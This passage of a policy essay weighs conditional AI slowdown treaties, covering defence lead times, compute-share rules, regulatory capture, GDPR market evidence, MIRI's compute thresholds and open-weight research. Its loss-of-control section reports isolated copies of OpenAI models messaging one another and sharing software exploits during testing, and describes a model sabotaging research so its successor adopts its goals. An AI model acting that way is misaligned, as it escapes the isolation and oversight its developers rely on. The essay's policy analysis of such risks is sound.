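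In such a period, a company like Mozilla can use the new model to search its most important code, fix the flaws it finds and get the updates to users. Half a year is long enough for much of this work, but probably not for a hospital to replace old equipment or for a country to build vaccine factories.

IFP estimates that AI's cyber abilities double roughly every five months. At that rate, they would grow about 2.5-fold over a lag of six and a half months and about 1.5-fold over three months. By the time attackers can freely use a given model, defenders may therefore have a considerably better one, if they can get access to it. A pause that applied only to closed developers would gradually remove this advantage, because open-weight models would keep improving while the defenders' best tools did not.

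### Whether a treaty would lengthen the delay

A treaty that bound all the leading states would avoid that problem. Chinese companies make Kimi and GLM, and an American company makes Ergo, so an agreement between China and the United States could cover the developers of the strongest open-weight models. It would also affect open research.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the US is four to eight months ahead of China in AI capabilities. If the US halted alone, they think China would need about a year to catch up, because it could no longer learn from new American models and methods. They think an international agreement could gain years, potentially decades. No comparable agreement exists to test this against, but their reasoning is sound. If every country that could soon reach a dangerous capability has agreed not to, the delay no longer depends on how far the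 leader is ahead of its closest rival.

IFP also considers how the US could gain time without China's agreement. It attributes the US's eight-month lead to a roughly tenfold advantage in compute. Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise that advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. By one industry estimate, stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models could add another seven months. In the best case the lead would exceed two years, though the theft of a model's weights could erase it overnight.

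Neither approach can recall a model that is already public. AISI warns that once a developer has released a model's weights, people can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. This is a problem for a treaty triggered by automated AI research, because open-weight models capable of serious cyberattacks may be widely available before AI can do most AI research, and the treaty would delay only later models.

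The collapse of a long agreement could also be dangerous in a way Kapoor and Narayanan don't discuss. Lifland and colleagues warn that countries might accumulate a lot of compute that they aren't using to improve AI. If the agreement then collapsed, they could start using it all for that purpose at once, and AI might advance faster than if there had been no treaty. Supporters of a treaty therefore have their own reason to want strong defences in place before it ends.

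### Using the time for defence

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare if companies and governments did it well. Restricting AI is therefore compatible with building defences, and most of the defences they recommend require time. Whether governments would use the extra time remains in dispute.

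IFP answers this objection by making defence part of the restriction. If AI crossed a threshold in IFP's proposed guidelines, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff out of the riskiest automated research. Some would go to running existing models for customers and developing applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The rest would go to making further automation safer, by improving the models or strengthening society's defences.

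IFP argues that this needn't slow innovation overall. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, as long as a jump like the one to Mythos did not happen every day. The freed computing power could support Operation Patchlight, a proposal to give defenders of critical infrastructure AI security tools and free compute. AI could also translate hundreds of millions of lines of old open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of security flaws. With better defences, AI could become more capable before pacing was necessary.

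IFP doesn't settle how best to divide the resources, or even whether the government should try to influence the division. Some resources are also much easier to move than others. A company can quickly switch chips from training to searching for bugs, but an AI researcher can't easily become a hospital technician or build a vaccine factory. The proposal would therefore do most for software whose owners can already repair it. Poorly defended institutions would still need the public money and organisation that Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have failed to provide.

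### The AI Futures Project's options

Lifland and colleagues have worked out more specific rules for the US government, and they recommend broadly similar ones for an international agreement.

| Option | Example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | Companies may prepare data to use in training later |
| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research | Safety research may also make models more capable |
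| Age limit on research models | Companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Auditors must recognise which work counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Each company stays below a 1 percent existential risk per month | Assessors must rely on subjective judgement |

Lifland and colleagues would start with the pause as a stopgap and then introduce either the compute shares or the age limit. The shares in the table would leave 5 percent of a company's compute for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research, to stop them from passing off other work as safety research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But publication could also discourage researchers from using the company's latest methods, which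 might make their work less relevant. Lifland and colleagues therefore suggest setting the minimum share for safety research at about 5 percent at first and raising it if the arrangement works.

The age limit has an advantage for resilience because the public would probably get each model before its developer could use it for AI research, giving outsiders time to find its dangers and adapt. The limit would also have little effect if AI turned out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt that AI will do so might accept it.

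In principle the group prefers the risk ceiling, because it would slow companies only when slowing down made them safer. But the ceiling in the example is very high, since three companies each running a 1 percent risk every month for a year and a half would create a combined risk of about 42 percent. The group offers the figure only as an illustration, based on its view that an unrestricted race would be even more dangerous. A government could also misuse subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a rule about shares of compute.

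Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate programming (their estimates range from 2027 to 2030). They disagree about whether to begin it sooner, but all support trying a moderate version now, and they recommend a pilot in which companies devote 5 to 20 percent of their compute to safety.

### Misuse and loss of control

The defences in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay protect against people who misuse AI, and some would also help against AI systems that escape human control. According to IFP, copies of OpenAI's models that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages during training and internal testing. The copies also found and shared ways to exploit flaws in software they could access. More secure software would have made this harder.

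Defences of this kind do much less about a model that sabotages AI research from inside the company. Such a model could use the access its developer gave it to make its successor pursue the first model's goals, and DNA screening or better-protected hospitals would not prevent that. Lifland and colleagues favour the nine-month age limit partly because it would delay when AI becomes capable of this. Kapoor and Narayanan's general answer to loss of control is to keep power away from AI systems, but a company that automates its research gives them power over what it builds next.

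## Whether a treaty would entrench leading companies and states

A treaty could make AI safer and still protect whichever companies and countries were ahead when it took effect. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the industry it should control. The economist George Stigler, who made the idea famous in 1971, argued that companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out.

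David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would entrench it. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead, but to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (The Patriot Post, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). Sacks prefers product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product has harmed them.

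By July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and they wanted a body that could limit access to dangerous ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the start to block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum, led by the United States, to certify countries as well as companies. Axios pointed out that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex certification process, while startups would find it much harder.

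A treaty would use many of the same tools, including audits, permits, technical standards and limits on what companies can build. These tools favour established companies in different ways, and some hardly favour them at all.

### Compliance costs

An audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small company's revenue. Suppose a treaty's audits, security rules and reports cost every developer it covers $50 million a year, a figure invented for illustration. That would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). For a developer with revenue of $100 million a year, it would be half.

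If F is the fixed cost and m is the share of revenue a company keeps as profit before paying it, the company loses money when its revenue is below

F / m

With a profit margin of 20 percent, a $50 million cost would put any covered developer with revenue below $250 million into the red.

Some of a treaty's costs would rise with the number of chips a company has, because more chips require more monitoring. Public institutes could also examine models at public expense, so developers would pay mainly for the staff who deal with the inspectors.

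*Ninety-five theses on AI* argues that safety testing and disclosure rules for training runs above $100 million are not a meaningful barrier to entry, because the computing power already costs so much. This is persuasive at this scale, since investors who will pay $100 million for a training run will probably pay a few million more for tests.

It is much less persuasive if the treaty sets a low threshold. Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would reach that threshold in about 2,800 hours. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, the run would cost about $11,000, and the paperwork could easily cost more. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ operations, the level they would ban, would cost about $1.1 million, which university groups and very young companies can afford.

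MIRI wants low thresholds in case small training runs turn out to be dangerous, but low thresholds also extend the treaty's burden to more small developers. Negotiators therefore have to trade off the safety margin against the effect on competition.

In a post on X in August, Amodei gave the standard reply to the charge of regulatory capture. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. His examples included SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also wanted stricter tests for the most advanced models.

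An exemption spares companies below the revenue threshold the cost of compliance but penalizes them for crossing it. With the invented figures above, a developer just under $500 million in revenue makes a profit of about $100 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it also has to pay $50 million for compliance, and its profit doesn't return to $100 million until revenue reaches $750 million. Some companies might prefer to stay small or sell themselves to a larger rival. Increasing the requirements gradually as revenue grows would reduce this problem.

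Revenue is also a poor indicator of danger. A well-funded startup can train a very capable model before it has sold anything, so a treaty that exempts companies with low revenue could leave out the kind of project it was meant to cover. An exemption based on compute or capability fits a treaty's purpose better, though it doesn't help a small company that wants to compete at the frontier.

### Licences and standards

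A licence system makes companies wait for permission. Kahn quotes Sacks' warning that an agency for AI would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". A delay hurts a newcomer more than an established developer, which can sell its older models while it waits.

A well-known example comes from the airline industry. Erick Erickson cites it in a Patriot Post column that he says Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote. The US Civil Aeronautics Board went 40 years without approving a new trunk carrier, its term for a major long-distance airline. The law then required applicants to show that the public needed their service, and existing airlines could argue that it didn't.

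An AI treaty's inspectors would assess whether a model was dangerous, not whether the market needed another one, so established companies would have fewer grounds for opposing a new competitor. The effect on new companies would also depend on the procedure. Scholefield and colleagues would let a developer proceed unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk, whereas Scher and colleagues would require advance approval for all training between their two thresholds. The second system would discourage investors in a new company more, because they could not be sure that the company would ever get permission.

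Whoever writes the standards can harm competition more than the licence itself does. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the leading AI companies to drug companies that design an approval process for generic drugs so expensive that none reach the market. An AI developer could do something similar by persuading officials to require its own security system or a test that suits its models. It might do this in good faith, since people tend to think their own methods are sensible.

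Officials would find it hard to write technical rules without the companies' help, because a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, depended on data that Anthropic chose to share. Sacks also questions whether METR is independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Hassabis' plan would give the industry another way to influence its regulator, because companies would fund the standards body.

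Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, has also worried about this. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, summarises his view that regulating too early could put bodies "captured by AI interests" in charge of regulation. Ball opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety, in 2024, but supported SB 53 the next year because new reasoning models had impressed him. He evidently didn't think every rule about frontier AI would favour the leading companies.

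A treaty moves the final decision from companies to governments, but each government will ask its own developers for advice. American and Chinese companies want different things, which might stop either group from writing the rules alone. But they share an interest in keeping out developers from other countries.

### A limit on capability

A ceiling on capability would help trailing AI companies catch up rather than freeze the ranking, provided that everyone could still develop AI up to the ceiling. In early December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. If a treaty stopped the leader at that point and the follower kept its pace, the follower would catch up in about three months. It might take longer, because followers learn partly from the leaders' newest models.

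A treaty would leave the leading company with its customers, chips and reputation. Rivals could still win those customers with lower prices or better service, but no longer by releasing a more capable model, which is how a little-known AI company can become a major one.

A ceiling on training compute can be much worse for newcomers. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations but let people keep using current AI. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A newcomer could not legally repeat either run, while companies that already had such models, or larger ones, could presumably keep selling access to them. Better algorithms would normally let the newcomer get more out of a smaller run, but the agreement would restrict research on them as well.

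The same limit on new training can affect companies that already own strong models very differently from companies that don't. Negotiators could reduce the difference by requiring the owners to sell access to everyone on equal terms. They would also need to decide which developers counted as existing ones, which might tempt companies to rush to qualify before the treaty is triggered.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

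There has been no AI treaty to study, so the best evidence comes from other regulation. The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, examined how the law affected vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor measurement and other services. These companies often receive personal data, such as the identifiers in cookies, so the law gave websites a reason to use fewer vendors.

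Throughout 2018, Johnson and colleagues visited more than 27,000 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They used a connection that made the visits appear to come from France, and recorded which vendors' domains the browser contacted.

| | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | down 15 percent | back to the earlier level |
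| Use of advertising vendors | down 24 percent | down 6 percent |
| Concentration among all vendors | up 17 percent | back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | up 25.3 percent | up 6.3 percent |

Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and companies owned by Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase in concentration. Whether a site asked its visitors for consent made no difference, which suggests that the increase came from the websites' own choices. Use of one group of smaller vendors, those that help sites comply with privacy law, more than doubled. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports the same overall pattern.

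The short-term figures are more reliable than the long-term ones. Three quarters of the drop in vendor use happened within two days of the deadline, so it is hard to attribute to anything but the law. The return to earlier levels is harder to interpret, because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade and there was no clean comparison group to show how many they would have used without the GDPR. The study measured vendors' market shares but not their prices, so it doesn't show whether websites paid more.

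Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept large vendors because those vendors had better products or seemed less of a legal risk. If so, small vendors lost customers whether or not they could afford to comply, which is a different mechanism from the one in the worked example. Something similar could happen under an AI treaty, even one that exempted small developers. A bank choosing an AI supplier might trust a model that official inspectors had examined more than one they had not.

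The study is also a poor guide to a treaty because the GDPR applied to vendors of any size that handled Europeans' personal data, and websites used many small vendors that they could drop. A treaty limited to frontier developers would cover only a few companies, all of them rich. It could discourage other companies from becoming frontier developers, but there would not be many small ones at the frontier for it to drive out.

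A treaty might also be enforced very differently. EU regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have relaxed their compliance when no penalties came. If states could check compliance with a treaty reliably, any effect on competition might last longer. Consistent with this, concentration stayed higher in advertising, which received the most attention from regulators, but this is one category in one year.

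Johnson and colleagues also cite studies of advertising restrictions, which may be more similar to a capability ceiling. These restrictions increased concentration in the markets for cigarettes and alcohol, plausibly because advertising helps new brands take customers from old ones. A ban on more capable models would likewise take away a newcomer's best way to win customers.

These effects may be too small to matter much. Kahn notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although big chains probably find the food safety rules easier to follow. Opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model, but the example shows that big companies can have a compliance advantage and still face plenty of competition.

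### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, the day Amodei made his proposals and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly supported them. The plaintiffs trace the beginnings of the alleged agreement to the employees' statement in July. They argue that subscribers get less for their money when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would require.

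These are allegations, and public approval of a rival's essay might not amount to an agreement. Amodei had written that the companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin the work.

Sacks told the companies that they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to build it, and that this required no change to antitrust law. But within a week, subscribers filed the lawsuit over an alleged agreement that sounded milder. If they win, companies that want to slow down together will need the government's help, which may be hard to get. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

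Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their complaint is therefore not aimed at treaties, in which governments would decide on the slowdown and make it law. But their point about value for money applies to a treaty too, since subscribers would wait longer for better models whoever ordered the delay.

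But a slowdown doesn't entrench the leaders by itself. A treaty that bound only the most advanced developers would, if anything, give their rivals a chance to overtake them. The leaders would gain a lasting advantage only if the rules also held back their rivals, or if the rivals were too far behind to catch up.

### Motive and effect

Much of the argument in 2026 was about why the companies wanted regulation, but Sacks has said his case doesn't depend on their motives. In March he accepted that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological, but said its proposals would still create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site.

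The motives behind a rule don't determine its effect on competition. Sincere people can propose a rule that crushes small competitors, and a selfish company can support one that does no harm. The nonprofits behind the draft treaties sell no AI models, yet MIRI's compute ceiling could protect companies that do. Evidence about motives is also ambiguous. According to Axios, the people with most to lose from a slowdown were lobbying hardest for regulation. Sacks would take this as a sign that the rules must secretly benefit them, but they might also be frightened. Trump, who opposed the calls to slow down, contradicted Sacks on what strong regulation would do to the leading companies when he asked why they would want regulation that "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

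A treaty's effect depends on its text, and anyone can check whether that text exempts small developers, whether it lets those behind develop AI up to the leader's level, and who gets a vote on the standards. Amodei's statement that he wants to help smaller competitors is weak evidence of a treaty's effect, but an exemption written into law is good evidence. His claim that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would restrain only "the very best models" and leave others free to catch up is likewise weak evidence until it is written into the text. That version would hurt Anthropic commercially if negotiators adopted it, but if they weakened it until it bound everyone equally, smaller companies would have a better case for calling it capture.

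### Unequal duties between states

States have even more reason than companies to worry about a treaty that preserves the existing order, because the best-known arms treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, does so. It lets members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their nuclear weapons but forbids them to help others get any. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

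In return, according to Carl Robichaud's essay for Asterisk, the nuclear powers promised the non-nuclear states that they would "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament, but set no deadline. When the Cold War ended more than 20 years later, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other. The treaty also promised help with civilian nuclear technology. India, which had not tested a bomb by the cut-off date, has long called the arrangement discriminatory.

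Most countries joined anyway, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. Robichaud argues that this is because the great majority weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against a bomb. Allies of the United States and the Soviet Union could rely on their protection. For most other members, nuclear weapons had little military or political value. Treaty advocates can fairly conclude that an unequal agreement can last for decades and attract almost every country.

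Advanced AI would be harder to give up than nuclear weapons, because a country can have modern hospitals and a growing economy without nuclear weapons but might fall behind in both without advanced AI. Robichaud himself notes that AI has widespread civilian uses and that blocking all further development would be undesirable. Governments would therefore probably demand much more in return for accepting a lower status.

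None of the main proposals for AI would copy the nuclear treaty's two classes of members. Scher and colleagues set the same compute ceiling for all members, including the United States and China. But those two countries would control the agreement's executive council at first. Scher and colleagues justify this on the grounds that it reflects "underlying geopolitical realities" and that having fewer parties makes it easier to change the rules. The coalition would also control exports of AI chips and the means of making them, and might impose sanctions on countries that stayed out. A government in Brazil or Nigeria could reasonably think the agreement would give it far less power than the United States or China, even with the same compute limits.

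### How Chinese commentators read the slowdown

In September Chinese commentators, many of them writing or quoted in Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's press group, accused American companies of using safety to protect the US lead. In the newspaper's *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, called the slowdown an attempt to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that audits and safety tests would slow competitors more than the leaders, because the leaders could absorb the cost. Sacks makes nearly the same argument, and the newspaper quoted him in support.

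Two days earlier, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) had quoted experts who thought the Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader struggling to stay in front wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would itself slow down.

State media are good evidence of how Beijing wants people to see the proposals, but not of what American companies intend. The analysts in the two articles all take the same view, so they are unlikely to be a fair sample of Chinese opinion. China's foreign ministry used milder language, calling for open and inclusive AI development and warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

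Still, the commentators had grounds for connecting safety with the US lead. Amodei's essay supported export controls on advanced chips, and Global Times quotes his warning that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". Trump, who rejected the slowdown, told reporters that the United States was ahead of China "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*.

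Ma's prediction did not account for a recent pause at OpenAI. A month earlier, Kahn had reported that the company paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. But OpenAI was responding to its own accident, not taking part in a general slowdown.

Whether a slowdown would preserve the US lead, which IFP puts at about eight months, depends on its form. If both countries agreed to halve their speed of AI development, China would need 16 months instead of eight to reach today's US level. If they agreed to cap AI at today's US level, China would catch up in eight months. Export controls would lengthen both periods. Chinese negotiators who suspected a trick would therefore have good reason to reject a proportional slowdown but less reason to reject a cap.

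The charge that a treaty would entrench American dominance fails against MIRI's agreement. Scher and colleagues list among its drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". It would limit the largest American training runs and give China a founding seat on the council, terms that a treaty meant to preserve American dominance would not include. Other countries could still object that it would leave two dominant powers instead of one.

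### Sharing the benefits

Treaty advocates can offer benefits to countries and companies that a treaty would otherwise disadvantage. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. For example, a government that gave up the chance to train its own frontier models could get computing power to run existing models in hospitals and schools.

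The nuclear treaty's promise of civilian technology is both a precedent and a warning. Robichaud explains in Asterisk that the American Atoms for Peace programme had spread civilian nuclear facilities around the world before the treaty, and helped countries develop the ability to make fuel for bombs. AI chips pose a similar problem because many can train models as well as run them. Monitored data centres would reduce the danger but leave recipients dependent on whoever controlled the centres.

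That dependence is already causing concern. In June the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government was studying the economic and security risks of losing access to American frontier models, partly because of that restriction. If one of America's closest allies is worried, a poorer country won't want to rely on a vague promise of access. Altman's plan might make such a country more nervous, because the proposed forum would reward compliance with access to frontier models and markets.

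A promise to share benefits would be more convincing if the treaty specified how much computing power each member would get and prevented any single government from withdrawing that access. This would require leading countries to give up some bargaining power, so the terms they were willing to accept would show how serious they were about sharing.

### The comparison with an unrestricted race

Treaty advocates also reply more generally that power over AI is becoming concentrated anyway. In his August post, Amodei argued that AI "*structurally*" tends to concentrate power because the best models need so much computing power. Open-weight models help somewhat, he wrote, but mainly shift power towards whoever owns the most chips. He thinks well-designed rules could both restrain the leading companies and make AI safer.

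Anthropic's growth supports his point about concentration. The $65 billion revenue rate that Kahn reported was more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, with no treaty to protect the company from competitors. If automated AI research lets a leader improve its models ever faster, rivals could fall too far behind to catch up. In that case, a limit on such research might preserve competition.

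Sacks takes the opposite view. In a remark that Kahn quotes, he said Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to hand out widely, whereas his own side thought it "too powerful to centralize". But a few companies can centralise AI without help from regulators, so he also needs to explain how the market would prevent this. His preferred remedy, product liability, discourages companies from causing harm but doesn't stop the most successful one from growing.

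The reply is also limited because it compares a treaty with a race that ends in extreme concentration, and neither side knows how likely that ending is. If followers stay within a few months of the leaders, as they did through most of 2026, the race is less concentrated than Amodei fears and a badly designed treaty could make matters worse. Scher and colleagues think their agreement carries less risk of authoritarian abuse than the present course. Their judgement compares a future in which a council of governments controls the world's AI chips with one in which a few companies control superintelligence.

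## Whether a treaty would harm open research and open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) users can download, reduce a few companies' control over AI because anyone with suitable chips can run and modify them. A treaty could make such models scarcer by limiting training compute, which would stop universities and small companies from building strong ones. It could also forbid developers to release the weights of some models, or keep researchers from pursuing or publishing certain ideas, such as cheaper training methods.

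Developers can't take back a model's weights after releasing them, whereas governments can lift any of these restrictions later, though they couldn't recover the years of research lost in the meantime.

Most conditional proposals, including the Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, deal mainly with training. Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would mainly cap compute. Scholefield and colleagues list audits, reporting and pauses, but no limits on research or releasing weights.

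This silence may not protect open developers. Scholefield and colleagues would require security audits above their compute threshold, and they note that attackers who obtain a model's weights can strip out its safeguards. Publishing weights makes them available to attackers, so an auditor might conclude that no open-weight developer above the threshold could pass. Limits on research could also come later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a compute cap alone would not pause AI, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms.

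### Compute and chips in the MIRI draft

The agreement by Scher and colleagues is much more explicit. It would require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. To train a model between those thresholds, a developer would have to submit all its training code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would then both have to approve the run in writing. MIRI's separate treaty text is more lenient, since a developer may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

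A second rule would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to register the location, type and number of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists, but it would affect many computer science departments. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would be covered, and their owner might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

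Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips so that an unmonitored group would be too slow for a large illegal training run. If n chips each perform r useful operations a second, a run of C operations takes

C / (n × r) seconds

If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed at standard precision, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, where approval becomes necessary, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient use, which cuts these times to 7.3 days and two years. Even then, a group cheating with 16 chips would have to wait a long time for a model of a size that companies were already training in 2025.

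### Research restrictions

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions cover research on training across scattered sites, better AI chips and better ways to make them. Officials would class each restricted topic as either "controlled", which researchers could pursue under monitoring, or "banned". Member states would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, teach or publish it. To check compliance, inspectors could interview researchers, track their employment and station auditors in high-risk organisations.

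Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal unless it advanced general abilities towards superintelligence. MIRI's treaty text has broader restrictions, which cover any improvement to the methods behind frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They defend it with an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. To keep the same abilities out of reach, inspectors would have to lower the size of the chip groups they monitor at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would fall below two chips after two years and below one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even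 if possible. A single discovery can also cut the necessary compute by more than a typical year's progress does. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it about sevenfold.

A treaty that leaves research free may have to keep tightening its limits on chips as algorithms improve, harming the universities it was meant to spare. This is a good objection to a long-lasting compute cap without research limits. It matters much less for a pause of a few months, because algorithms would not improve enough in that time to undermine the cap.

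The precedents that Scher and colleagues offer are only partly reassuring. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government used this rule to try to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech. Until 1996 the United States also treated cryptography as a military export, which held back its use by private companies. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, by contrast, biologists agreed among themselves to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. The AI restrictions would be more like the first two cases, since governments would impose them and many researchers would object.

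The research that the draft treaty would restrict would also be hard to separate from safety research. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, partly to make AI safer, and it became one of the main ways to make chatbots useful. An official applying the draft's rules to a similar idea would have to guess whether it would advance capabilities too much, probably before anyone had tested it at scale.

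### Existing models, and what a university could still do

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them with openly released weights. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using the open-weight models but feasible to prevent large modifications, so they propose capping further training at 10²³ operations and requiring approval above 10²².

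A university group could do a good deal within these limits. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that it processes. With just under 10²² operations, the group could train a model of nine billion parameters on about 180 billion tokens without needing permission. It could instead further train an existing open model of 70 billion parameters on more than 20 billion tokens, which is plenty for most specialised uses. It could also study the inner workings of open models, check them for dangerous behaviour and adapt them to a local language. The treaty's officials could authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, medical technology and some other purposes.

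Under a treaty, a university research group could not train a new model to compete with the frontier, but hardly any university can afford that anyway. The group would lose more from the treaty's rules on research. If a student found a way to train general-purpose models with a tenth of the compute, the group would probably have to report the discovery and keep it secret, even if it had made the discovery on a single chip. AI companies could keep earning money from their existing models while these rules were in force, but academics depend on publishing new results for their careers.

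### Why openness is valuable

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes what society would lose if open models disappeared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who hold the normal technology view, both co-wrote it. Outside researchers need a model's weights for many kinds of work on security, safety and how models reach their answers. Some studies also need a model without safety filters. For example, simulating how people behave online requires generating toxic speech, which most closed models would suppress.

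Other scientists can repeat an experiment on an open model years later, but often can't on a closed one because companies regularly retire their models. A treaty meant to give safety researchers more time would partly defeat its purpose if it took away the open models they could use to check one another's results.

Openness also helps competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that renting the chips to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. A company that downloads the weights avoids this expense. Hospitals and banks can run an open model on their own machines without sending confidential data to its developer. But Kapoor and colleagues add that open models do little to reduce concentration among chipmakers, and that weights alone often aren't enough for science. For instance, a researcher tracing the source of a model's biases also needs the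 training data, which many open developers don't release.

Open weights would also protect poorer countries from a repeat of June's restriction on Fable 5, because no government can switch off a model that people abroad have already downloaded. Releasing weights is dangerous for the same reason, so a treaty can't remove the danger without also removing the protection.

### What open models add to existing risks

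People who want to restrict open models often list the harmful things someone could do with them. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a list like this proves little, because criminals may be able to do the same things with a search engine or a closed model. They ask how much risk an open model adds to what already exists, and break the question into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
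2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

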